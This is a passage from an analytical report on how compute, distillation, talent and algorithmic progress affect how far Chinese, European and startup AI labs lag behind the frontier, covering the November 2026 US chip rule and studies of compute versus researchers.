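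Distillation still depends on a pretrained base model, and the largest Qwen model shows how much compute that can take. It has nearly as many active parameters as R1. If Alibaba trained it on as much text as DeepSeek used for V3, its pretraining took about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, against 3.3 × 10^24 for V3. The distillation itself took little compute because a good base model already existed and DeepSeek had already done the reinforcement learning.

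There is less evidence across many tests. Olmo 3, an open model from the American institute Ai2, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. Distillation was only part of how it was trained, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper bound on the saving from distillation. OpenAI distilled its "mini" models from larger ones, and they seem to have several times fewer parameters and only slightly lower scores on many benchmarks. They do worse on factual knowledge, where DeepSeek's smaller V4 model also fell furthest behind its larger one.

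Distillation needs little data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens, which is about 0.03% of V3's pretraining text. But distillation cannot replace reinforcement learning entirely. A model that has to carry out long tasks with tools needs to learn from its own mistakes, which requires training environments and chips. Leading labs can also limit distillation by keeping their best models private or selling them only to selected customers.

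Zhu Wenjia, who leads post-training at ByteDance, described another drawback of distillation in December 2026. He said a lab that adds a few trillion tokens of distilled data quickly gets a better model but can no longer tell whether its own pretraining was any good. 邓 and 张 also report that he expects future models to do more of their reasoning in an internal form that nobody can read, which would make their outputs less useful for training. A few trillion tokens is hundreds of times more than DeepSeek used for the Qwen models, which suggests that labs may distil on a much larger scale than in the published experiments.

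Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times" without closing it. If that means three to five times, a gap of two to three times remains, and the lag falls from 11 months to between three and six. The observed lag is six to nine months, so distillation may help less than Ho thinks, or Chinese labs may have other handicaps. One could be data. According to 钛媒体's *字节公开AGI自研路线* (2026), Zhu put the leading labs' pretraining data at close to 200T, presumably trillions of tokens, which is six times what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

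### The accusations and the replies

By April 2026 Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted by Epoch AI, suggests about 10,000 tokens per exchange, which would make 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. Lambert thinks that much data could noticeably improve a model's post-training. Anthropic has both a commercial and a political interest in the accusation, since it argues in a policy essay about 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up.

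After Kimi K3, the US government also accused Moonshot of building a "sophisticated internal platform" on American intellectual property. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency alleged that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, had extracted "capabilities worth billions" since 2024. Fedasiuk (2026) sides with the accusers in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*. China's foreign ministry called the claims "groundless" and said the country's progress came from its own science. CEPA objected that Washington had recast a technical achievement as theft.

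The agencies also claimed that distillation let DeepSeek understate its $5.6 million training cost. The claim is only partly fair, because DeepSeek had said the figure covered only the final run. If DeepSeek trained on American models' outputs, the figure is still accurate for that run but leaves out compute that others paid for.

Outside researchers have looked for signs of distillation by comparing which words each model overuses and drawing a kind of family tree. One reading of the results is that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Ho gives this limited weight, and mentions suggestions that Anthropic's own models may have been trained on DeepSeek's data. Together, the accusations make it likely that some Chinese labs distil, but none of them measures how much distillation helped.

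### ByteDance as a test in reverse

ByteDance is projected to have about ten times DeepSeek's compute in 2026. In May, Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was considering $70 billion in capital spending for the year, compared with the $7.4 billion that DeepSeek raised from investors. If compute determines which labs lead, ByteDance should be well ahead of DeepSeek.

ByteDance's lead over DeepSeek must have been much smaller than its compute would suggest. By the usual formula, ten times the compute is worth a lead of about 11 months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was eight months behind the American frontier in April, so an 11-month lead over DeepSeek would have put ByteDance three months ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic. Instead, ByteDance's best model trailed Claude in March, and in December Zhu admitted to a clear gap with both American labs. ByteDance may still have been the best Chinese lab early in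 the year, since Stanford's index listed its model as the top Chinese one.

The comparison is a little unfair to ByteDance, because much of its spending goes to its apps, and chips bought in 2026 could not have trained a model that was already out in March. If the share of its compute that went to research were 40% of DeepSeek's share, its tenfold advantage would shrink to fourfold, worth less than seven months.

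Inefficient training may explain some of the rest. Ho guesses that Doubao Pro, an earlier ByteDance model, was inefficient for its size, as he thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were. ByteDance's engineers are good at keeping chips busy, though. According to 钛媒体, a training system they built in 2023 uses more than 55% of its chips' theoretical speed, at least 1.3 times what common open-source software achieves. By the formula, a factor of 1.3 is worth about five weeks.

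ByteDance has also turned down distillation, which its rivals allegedly use. Its founder told the Seed team in July that it would not rely on the technique, according to TechNode's *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance’s Seed Team Won’t Rely on AI Distillation* (2026). If distillation is worth a factor of three and DeepSeek uses it, a tenfold chip advantage over DeepSeek shrinks to an effective 3.3-fold, or about six months. That would fit the evidence, but so would the simpler explanation that ByteDance, like Meta, has had plenty of chips and mediocre methods.

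ByteDance is responding by scaling up, with reported plans for a 5 trillion-parameter model. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) describes how the company restructured the team that builds its base models. Zhu said ByteDance would not invest in other general-purpose model companies, so that all its compute could go to its own next model.

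### The chip rule of November 2026

It is hard to tell whether compute produces good models or good models earn the money to buy compute. When a government suddenly restricts some labs' compute, it creates a natural experiment, because it changes one cause while leaving others mostly alone. The US Commerce Department did this on 19 November 2026.

Chinese labs had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries, which did not count as importing them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. It also requires licences for shipping such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export-control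 office, says the rule aims to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing limits.

KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts the threshold at only about 750 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s. Pretraining DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 750 H100s would take 15 months if each chip ran at about 330 trillion FLOP per second, a sixth of its specified 8-bit speed. Kimi K3 is probably larger. Pretraining it on the same chips would take almost four years if the same share of its parameters is active as in V3 and Moonshot trained it on as much text as V4-Pro.

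Labs differ in how much the rule affects them, which makes the experiment more useful. The Information, cited by KIberblick, reports that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for Kimi K3. ByteDance is also exposed, since SemiAnalysis counts it as Oracle's largest customer, and their biggest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, may reach about 250,000 B300e. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts* (2026) reports that ByteDance has now pretrained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips. But Blablová and Rahman find in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that the leading Chinese developers, including ByteDance and DeepSeek, still rely mainly on Nvidia.

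The first reports of delays came from unnamed people at or near the labs.

| Model | Original plan | Plan before the chip rule | Possible date under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu's GLM-5.5 (about 3 trillion parameters) | November 2026 | End of 2026 | First quarter of 2027 or later |
| Moonshot's Kimi K4 | About January 2027, six months after K3 | – | Mid-2027 or later, if all foreign compute is lost |

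Zhipu was already one or two months late before the chip rule could have had any effect. One person who spoke about GLM-5.5 blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic, The Business Times reports. The chip rule might add up to three more months, or longer. This suggests that distillation helped Zhipu but was not the main thing keeping it near the frontier. The evidence is weak, though, because it compares a delay that has happened with a forecast.

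The experiment has other flaws. The rule came four months after Kimi K3 set off a debate in Washington, so it was partly a response to Chinese success. Chinese labs were already short of compute. 财新网's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) reports that DeepSeek blamed a lack of computing power for the limits it placed on users four days before the rule took effect, and describes model releases as slowing across the industry. The United States may also grant licences, or labs may find more Chinese chips. Still, the market seems to expect the rule to have a real effect. Data centre operators in Asia have been approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the rental price of a B300 fell 7% between the end of October and 24 November.

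### Results to watch for in 2027

It is fairer to measure a lab's lag on the day it releases each model, using tests the labs have not seen. At other times, the lag also depends on how often the lab releases models. If Moonshot waits 12 months between Kimi releases instead of six, its best model will be three months older on average, even if each new model is as close to the frontier at release as the last.

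If the rule stopped a lab's compute from growing while the leaders' grew fourfold in a year, the compute gap would also widen fourfold, and the lag would grow by ln 4 / ln 12 = 0.56 years, or nearly seven months. If compute keeps labs near the frontier, Moonshot's lag should be nearly that much longer by the end of 2027, and labs that rented less abroad should fall behind by less. If Moonshot did lose its foreign chips but still releases Kimi K4 on time and as close to the frontier as K3 was, the claim that large compute is necessary will look weaker. A K4 released in early 2027 would be weak evidence either way, because Moonshot could have done most of the training before November.

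GLM-5.5 will provide more evidence of how much distillation helps, because Zhipu has to finish it with less access to American models' answers. A strong result would suggest that the accusers overestimated that help. A weak result would be ambiguous, because the chip rule affects the same model. ByteDance's next large model will be a cleaner test of the effect of compute, since the company says it does not distil. If the model reaches the frontier while Moonshot and Zhipu fall behind, chips will be the most likely reason. If it trails them again despite several times their compute, ByteDance will, like Meta, be behind labs with less compute.

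## Mistral, Ai2, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines: talent with little compute

Chinese labs stayed within a year of the frontier partly by learning the leaders' methods from outside. Mistral, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines started with an advantage, because their founders had held senior positions at Google DeepMind, Meta or OpenAI and knew those methods first-hand. If talent could substitute for compute, one of the three should have reached the frontier with few chips. None has so far, though Safe Superintelligence has shown almost no one its work. The non-profit Ai2 is testing a narrower idea, that careful work on data can save a lab most of its training compute.

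### Mistral

Arthur Mensch left Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix left Meta, to found Mistral in Paris in 2023. Lample and Lacroix had worked on the first Llama model. Mistral's first model, released that September, had 7 billion parameters and beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 in the company's own tests. In February 2024 Mistral said its new flagship, Mistral Large, was second only to GPT-4 among models that anyone could buy access to. The claim relied heavily on one exam-style benchmark, and Anthropic's Claude 3 overtook Mistral Large a week later.

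Mistral has not been as close to the frontier since. In December 2025 its Mistral Large 3 entered Chatbot Arena in sixth place among open-weight models. Mistral had trained it on 3,000 Nvidia H200s, which have the same specified 8-bit speed as H100s, so the cluster was about a ninetieth the size of xAI's Colossus 1. Ten months earlier xAI, also founded in 2023, had taken first place in the overall ranking. Both companies hired good researchers, but xAI had far more money for chips. By July 2026 the open-weight leaders in Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026) were the Chinese models GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

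Mistral has started to build its own data centres. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips, according to Laurent (2026), in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*. That is about $60,000 a chip, which suggests Nvidia's newest generation at the time. At 2.5 H100e each, they come to about 35,000 H100e, a fiftieth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a fiftyfold gap implies a lag of

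t = ln 50 / ln 12 = 1.57 years

or about 19 months. The real gap should be somewhat smaller, because Mistral has rented chips as well.

Much of the planned capacity is for other companies. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ASML, Amadeus, Capgemini, CMA CGM and the French state investor Caisse des Dépôts have bought multi-year shares of it. Microsoft agreed in July to use part of Mistral's European infrastructure, and *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (La Clé Publique, 2026) puts the deal at several billion dollars. In September Mistral raised €3 billion, about what Anthropic spends on compute in a month, at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Part of the money is for training.

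Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* describes the contest to build the most powerful model as the central question of the first wave of generative AI. Mistral now sells control, letting customers run its models on private hardware and keep their data to themselves. This position is convenient for a company that has fallen in the rankings, but it has attracted more than 125 large customers. Mistral's rank in 2026 therefore partly reflects its choice of market. Its decline during 2024 and 2025, when it was still promoting its models on benchmark scores, is better evidence that its founders' skill could not make up for a shortage of chips.

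### Ai2 and the value of better data

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle in 2014. It publishes the training data and code for its Olmo models as well as the weights. The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to its open models in 2025. Anthropic would spend that much on compute in a day and a half.

Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025. According to Epoch AI, it outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. The largest version has 32 billion parameters, all of them active, and Ai2 pretrained it on about 5.9 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that took

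6 × 32 billion × 5.9 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP

A model of the same size with six times as many tokens would need about 6.8 × 10^24.

Better data alone probably didn't save that much compute. Patel and Han estimate that improvements in public training data cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.5 a year. At that rate, a sixfold saving would take more than four years. Distillation also contributed, so some of the compute Ai2 saved had already gone into the models whose outputs it used.

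The rivals' extra tokens may also have improved their models only slightly. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, six times the compute lowers a model's loss by only about 9%. Labs often accept such a small gain when training small models, because small models cost less to run. Ai2 could therefore skip most of the tokens and make up the difference with modestly better data.

The saving also probably would not carry over to the frontier. Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less as models grow, and Liang Wenfeng estimates that the largest models now have about 800 billion active parameters, which is 25 times Olmo's total parameter count. Good data made Ai2 competitive among small open models, but Ai2 publishes its data and methods, so a lab with a hundred times its compute can use them too.

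### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" (Fortune, 2024). Investors paid for the founders' reputations, putting in $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion and another $2 billion in April 2025 at $32 billion. Alphabet and Nvidia were among the backers, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*.

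According to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026), SSI had released no model, product or paper by 14 November 2026. It therefore has no benchmark score, and outsiders can't estimate how far it lags behind the frontier. An investor said in August that a launch was imminent, but none came.

In July 2026 Nvidia invested in Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and promised it access to its new Vera Rubin systems. SSI said the money would let it multiply its compute by ten within a year, and added, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling." Levy wrote that "deep learning happens when a small, cracked team operates a big computer" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). SSI's founders evidently think a small group can find promising ideas with a modest number of chips but needs many more to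 turn them into a leading model.

Nobody outside SSI can check whether its ideas are good. NVIDIA (2026) says it invested after getting rare access to SSI's research. Nvidia knows the field well, but it also earns money when SSI buys its chips, so the investment is weak evidence of a breakthrough. Neither company disclosed the amount. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of multiple billions of dollars, and FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) gives $5 billion. If the $5 billion figure is right, SSI has raised about $8 billion, or $160 million for each of its roughly 50 employees.

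### Thinking Machines

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. It raised $2 billion that year at a $12 billion valuation, a record for a first round, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Unlike SSI, it sells a product, Tinker, which lets customers adapt models to their own tasks.

Its first full model, Inkling, came out on 15 July 2026 with open weights. It scored 41 on the Artificial Analysis index, which made it the best American open-weight model, 3 points ahead of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, but the overall leader, Claude Fable 5, had 60. Inkling was 2 points below Meta's Muse Spark, which was itself a point behind February's Claude Opus 4.6 when it came out in April. Inkling was therefore probably at least five months behind the frontier, and perhaps much more. On the newer version of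 the index it has 25 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Inkling (Xhigh)*, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5.

Thinking Machines trained Inkling, which has 41 billion active parameters, on 45 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Yet The Decoder judged GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 similar or better on text and code, at slightly lower prices. By this rough comparison, a team full of former OpenAI researchers got no more out of its compute than DeepSeek had three months earlier. But Inkling was the team's first large model, and it uses some of its capacity to process images and sound.

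Thinking Machines also benefited from other labs' compute. Axios reports that the last phase of Inkling's training used data from open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The company called Inkling "not the strongest overall model available today", in a passage Willison quotes, and recommended it as a base for customers to adapt.

Two weeks later Thinking Machines released Inkling Small, a model with 12 billion active parameters, which Artificial Analysis (2026) scored at 40. If the company trained both models on the same amount of text, the larger one used more than three times the compute and scored one point higher. Post-training may explain the small gap, since a small model can learn much of what the index tests from good training examples. The company's next releases were also small models. According to Sacra, Inkling 2 Small followed on 5 November, at first without open weights.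 Inkling 2 Mini scored 20 on the newer index later that month.

### Chips on order

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and Thinking Machines have both signed large contracts with Nvidia, but most of the chips have yet to arrive. Nvidia invested in Thinking Machines and agreed to supply it with at least a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems from early 2027. FutureSearch reports that Thinking Machines also has a Google Cloud contract worth billions of dollars and an order for 5,000 B300 chips. It forecasts that SSI will have 0.29 gigawatts of compute in 2028.

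The table converts power into chips at Epoch AI's 2025 rate of 865 H100e per megawatt, except in the first row and for OpenAI in 2025. Newer chips do more per watt, so the later figures are too low for every lab.

| Lab | Capacity | Date | Rough H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 13,800 chips | Financed in March 2026 | 35,000 |
| SSI | 0.29 GW (forecast) | 2028 | 250,000 |
| Thinking Machines | At least 1 GW (agreed) | From early 2027 | 865,000 |
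| OpenAI | 1.9 GW | End of 2025 | 1,743,000 |
| OpenAI | About 12 GW (company forecast) | End of 2027 | 10 million |

The last row uses Epoch AI's interpretation of an internal OpenAI forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts. If these figures are about right, SSI will have roughly as much compute in 2028 as xAI had in mid-2025, and a fortieth of what OpenAI expects to have in 2027.

Delaying the move to large-scale compute puts a lab at a disadvantage. SSI spent two years on research before it arranged to scale up, and OpenAI's compute grew about 16-fold during 2024 and 2025. xAI bought its chips first and reached the top of Chatbot Arena in less than two years. FutureSearch expects SSI to have its first frontier model in April 2031 and Thinking Machines in January 2032. It counts a model as frontier if it ranks in the top five on a recognised index or if independent experts judge it to be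 in that class. The ranges around those dates are very wide, so the forecasts show little more than that FutureSearch expects neither lab to catch up soon.

### Where researchers go

Small labs also have trouble keeping the people they were built around. Gross, then SSI's chief executive, left for Meta during its hiring campaign in June 2025, after SSI had reportedly rejected Meta's takeover offer. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, went to Meta that October. In January 2026 two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI. Inflection and Adept had larger losses in 2024, when Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff, and Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and much of his team.

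All of these people moved to companies with more compute, but those companies could also pay more. A researcher who leaves a startup for Meta may want chips, money or a better chance of seeing the work succeed, and the move alone doesn't show which. Cases of researchers accepting lower pay for access to more chips would be better evidence, but nobody seems to have collected them.

According to Epoch AI, junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses that this pay gap partly explains why the vast majority of Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. He also has anecdotal evidence that Chinese researchers see the United States as the most desirable place to work.

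Some researchers move the other way, for example from OpenAI to Mistral. The flow from universities to companies is much more one-sided, and universities have the fewest chips. Compute seems to matter less to researchers' decisions among the labs that have the most of it. Anthropic has kept more of its hires than Meta, although Meta's lab had slightly more compute at the end of 2024.

Well-known founders can often get compute because of their talent. Sutskever and Murati left one of the best-supplied labs, and by the end of July 2026 Nvidia had promised each of them a very large number of chips. Few researchers have that option. A junior researcher who wants to run large experiments has to join a lab that already has the chips, and that lab can usually also pay more.

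## Studies of whether better algorithms can replace compute

None of the small labs founded by well-known researchers has reached the frontier, but there are too few of them to show whether better algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips. Some researchers have studied that question directly by retraining models with outdated methods, adding up the compute used to develop individual inventions, and comparing what labs spend on chips with what they spend on people. Most of this work covers pretraining, and much of its data ends in 2024 or earlier.

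### Gains that grow with scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the compute needed for a given result fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. The estimate is based on a comparison of hundreds of published models, so it does not identify the inventions responsible. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct that figure from the contributions of individual inventions.

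In one study, researchers started with a small Transformer, the kind of network behind today's leading language models. They changed one component at a time, such as the rule for adjusting the parameters or the way the model keeps track of word order, and measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of these changes raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

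The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results gives a factor of 21.7 for all the changes since the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. A model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Including other researchers' estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, tokenizers and better data brings the total to about 76, but the 22,000 to be explained is 290 times larger.

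Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the training compute of notable models in 2023, gives a factor of 352.

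Changing how labs divide compute between model size and training text also mattered more in larger runs. Kaplan and colleagues had advised labs to put most of any extra compute into a bigger model. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and training text should grow at the same rate, a rule called Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it. By calculation, this change was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute at the scale of 2023 training runs.

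Together the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for a factor of about 1,309. Changes that help equally at every scale add a factor of about 2.6, which brings the total to 3,360. Because these gains multiply, their shares have to be compared in logarithms:

ln 1,309 / ln 3,360 = 7.18 / 8.12 = 0.88

Two changes whose value depends on scale produced 88% of the reconstructed progress. On this account, most of the measured gain after 2017 came from using a few inventions in ever larger training runs. The Transformer's gain was a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute levels, and it would have stayed there if training runs had stopped growing. Slower growth in compute would therefore slow algorithmic progress too. It could also keep researchers from noticing new inventions that help only in large runs.

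The earlier lag calculation assumed that better methods cut the compute needed threefold a year, which would let a lab that cannot get more chips close a tenfold gap with the leader's present position in 25 months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the rates implied by Gundlach and colleagues' work at 2.5 times a year at frontier scale and 1.5 times at small scale. Closing the same gap would take 30 months at the frontier rate and nearly six years at the small-scale rate. A lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute is closer to the frontier case, and a university is closer to the small-scale case.

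Gundlach and colleagues also conclude that large developers have gained more from algorithms than small ones. This is true relative to LSTMs, but every serious lab already uses Transformers. In their example, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but stays twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. A tenfold compute gap between two labs with the same design is therefore still tenfold. Gains that depend on scale hurt the smaller lab when only the larger lab can properly test a new design.

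The 88% figure depends on a long extrapolation, because the largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and DeepSeek-V3 has about 23,000 times as many. The result also depends on how well the LSTMs were tuned, and hardly anyone has studied how to train very large LSTMs. The 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and 22,000 remains unexplained.

Better data could explain much of that gap, since Gundlach and colleagues did not test it. Patel and Han did, and found that better data had saved more compute than better model recipes. Their oldest dataset held only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages linked on Reddit. The newest draw on the whole web and use a trained classifier to choose text that improves models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats both explanations as plausible and notes that changing some of the assumptions could move estimates of software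 progress by close to a factor of ten. If data was the larger factor, labs with little compute are better off than the 88% suggests, because anyone can download a public dataset.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* ties algorithmic progress to compute even more tightly, partly by assuming that experiments are its only input. OpenAI's 2025 spending forecasts imply that compute will grow more slowly from about 2028, which in the paper's model delays AI that can finish month-long tasks with a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033. The paper's evidence is that task length rose with training compute at a similar rate in Meta's Llama 3.1 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. This supports the link between training compute and capability, but does not test whether more or better researchers could have improved the methods without more chips.

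### What an invention costs

A method that helps only in large training runs can still take little compute to invent. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the models they were based on. For each one, Barnett estimated the total FLOP used to train every model in the original paper, including those trained only to test one component. Barnett separately recorded the combined speed of the researchers' chips, because some inventions need many chips for a short time.

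| Innovation | Total compute (FLOP) | Chip speed (trillion FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens (2016) | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer (2017) | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| RMSNorm, which keeps values inside the network stable (2019) | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| ZeRO, which divides a model's memory among chips (2020) | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention (2022) | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |

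"Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the Transformer, reports training all its models on one machine with eight chips. DeepSeek later used about 80,000 times as much compute to pretrain V3.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could still have developed under a limit on compute. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out about half, as would a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that American chip controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries already have enough hardware for this kind of work.

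Among algorithmic innovations that took a meaningful amount of compute, the total compute used to develop them grew 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware grew 2.1-fold. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. Mistral trained a single model on three times as many chips in 2025, so a fairly small lab could still meet that requirement.

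These figures understate the compute needed to find a good method. Barnett counted the experiments in successful papers, but not the failed ideas or the later work that confirmed the method in larger models. The study also leaves out the private inventions of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which work at the largest scales. On the other hand, researchers under a real cap would have used their chips more sparingly, so a cap might have blocked fewer than half of the methods. The missing failures seem the more serious problem. A small lab has enough compute to develop a particular invention, but a large lab can try many more ideas, and nobody knows in advance which ones will work.

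### Experiments and final runs

Lab budgets show how expensive it is to search for better algorithms. When MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, they had to disclose their R&D compute spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared those totals with the estimated cost of training the models each company released. They estimated training costs from each model's FLOP, assuming that chips reached 15 to 35% of their specified speed in pretraining and rented for $1.50 to $3 an hour. They matched spending to models released one quarter later, because labs pay for research before the model comes out.

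| Lab | Period | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs | Other R&D compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

All three labs spent far more on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models than on the models they sold. The shares are of spending rather than FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so experiments probably made up a smaller share of FLOP than of spending.

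Labs that log their own compute report similar splits between development and final training runs. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) attributes about 82% of compute to development and the rest to final runs. Development's share was 68.5% in pretraining and more than 91% in every later stage. For Moshi, a speech model from the French lab Kyutai, *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) attributes under 4% of compute to final training, 71% to design and tuning, and almost 14% to debugging and failed runs.

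A rival that already knows which ideas work can avoid some of the compute used for experiments. If a leader tries ten designs at scale and one succeeds, a follower that learns which one worked needs to run only that design. The follower might learn this from a paper, a rumour or the finished model's behaviour, or get some of the benefit through distillation. Even knowing that something is possible helps a lab decide where to look. In the extreme case, a follower that did only the final run would need about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute. That tenfold difference is about the size of the gap between American and Chinese developers.

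Actual followers save much less. For every dollar of final training, MiniMax spent $4.40 on total R&D compute, while OpenAI spent $10.40, or 2.4 times as much. OpenAI's ratio was only 1.3 times Z.ai's. These differences are close to the factor of 1.5 to 3 by which Chinese labs seem to do better than expected from their chips alone, so skipped experiments could account for much of that advantage.

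The match may be a coincidence. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost went to one video model, Hailuo 02, whose compute Denain and Wu had to guess. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, the same as Z.ai's, but this is an underestimate because the total still includes the experiments for those models. Denain and Wu do not claim to have shown that followers save on experiments, because their estimates cover three labs and have wide margins of error.

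Part of the search is also hard to skip. Post-training has the highest share of development compute, and much of that work is adjusting data and settings to the lab's own model. Zhipu cannot work out which settings will suit GLM just from knowing that OpenAI's method succeeded.

### Trading researchers for chips

A lab that cannot skip experiments might choose them better. More or better researchers could design smaller tests, spot bad ideas before spending compute on them and learn more from each run. Whether this works depends on how easily research labour replaces research compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used a standard formula for combining the two:

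F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is the compute available for research, L is the number of researchers, γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity. Researchers and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either limits what the other can achieve. If σ is 0, they work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. If σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

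If a lab hired ten times as many researchers but got no more chips, the increase in its research would depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute (K) and researchers (L). The lab would do 4.6 times as much research if σ is 2.58, but only 1.8 times as much if σ is 0.5. These figures set K and L to 1 at the start and γ to 0.5, an arbitrary choice that weights them equally. With σ = 2.58, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is 0.61, and 10^0.61 is 4.1. The average of 1 and 4.1 is 2.55, and raising it to the power 1.63 gives 4.6. With σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1, the average of 1 and 0.1 is 0.55, and 1/0.55 is 1.8.

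| Elasticity (σ) | Research effort with 10 times the researchers and the same chips | Researchers needed to match a rival that has 10 times the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 2.5 times the rival's |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times the rival's |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | No number is enough |
| 0 | No change | No number is enough |

The last column matters most to a lab with little compute. If σ is 2.58, a lab with a tenth of its rival's chips could make up the difference with two and a half times as many people, which is expensive but possible. If σ is 0.5, the lab would reach only a fifth of its rival's research effort, even with an unlimited number of researchers.

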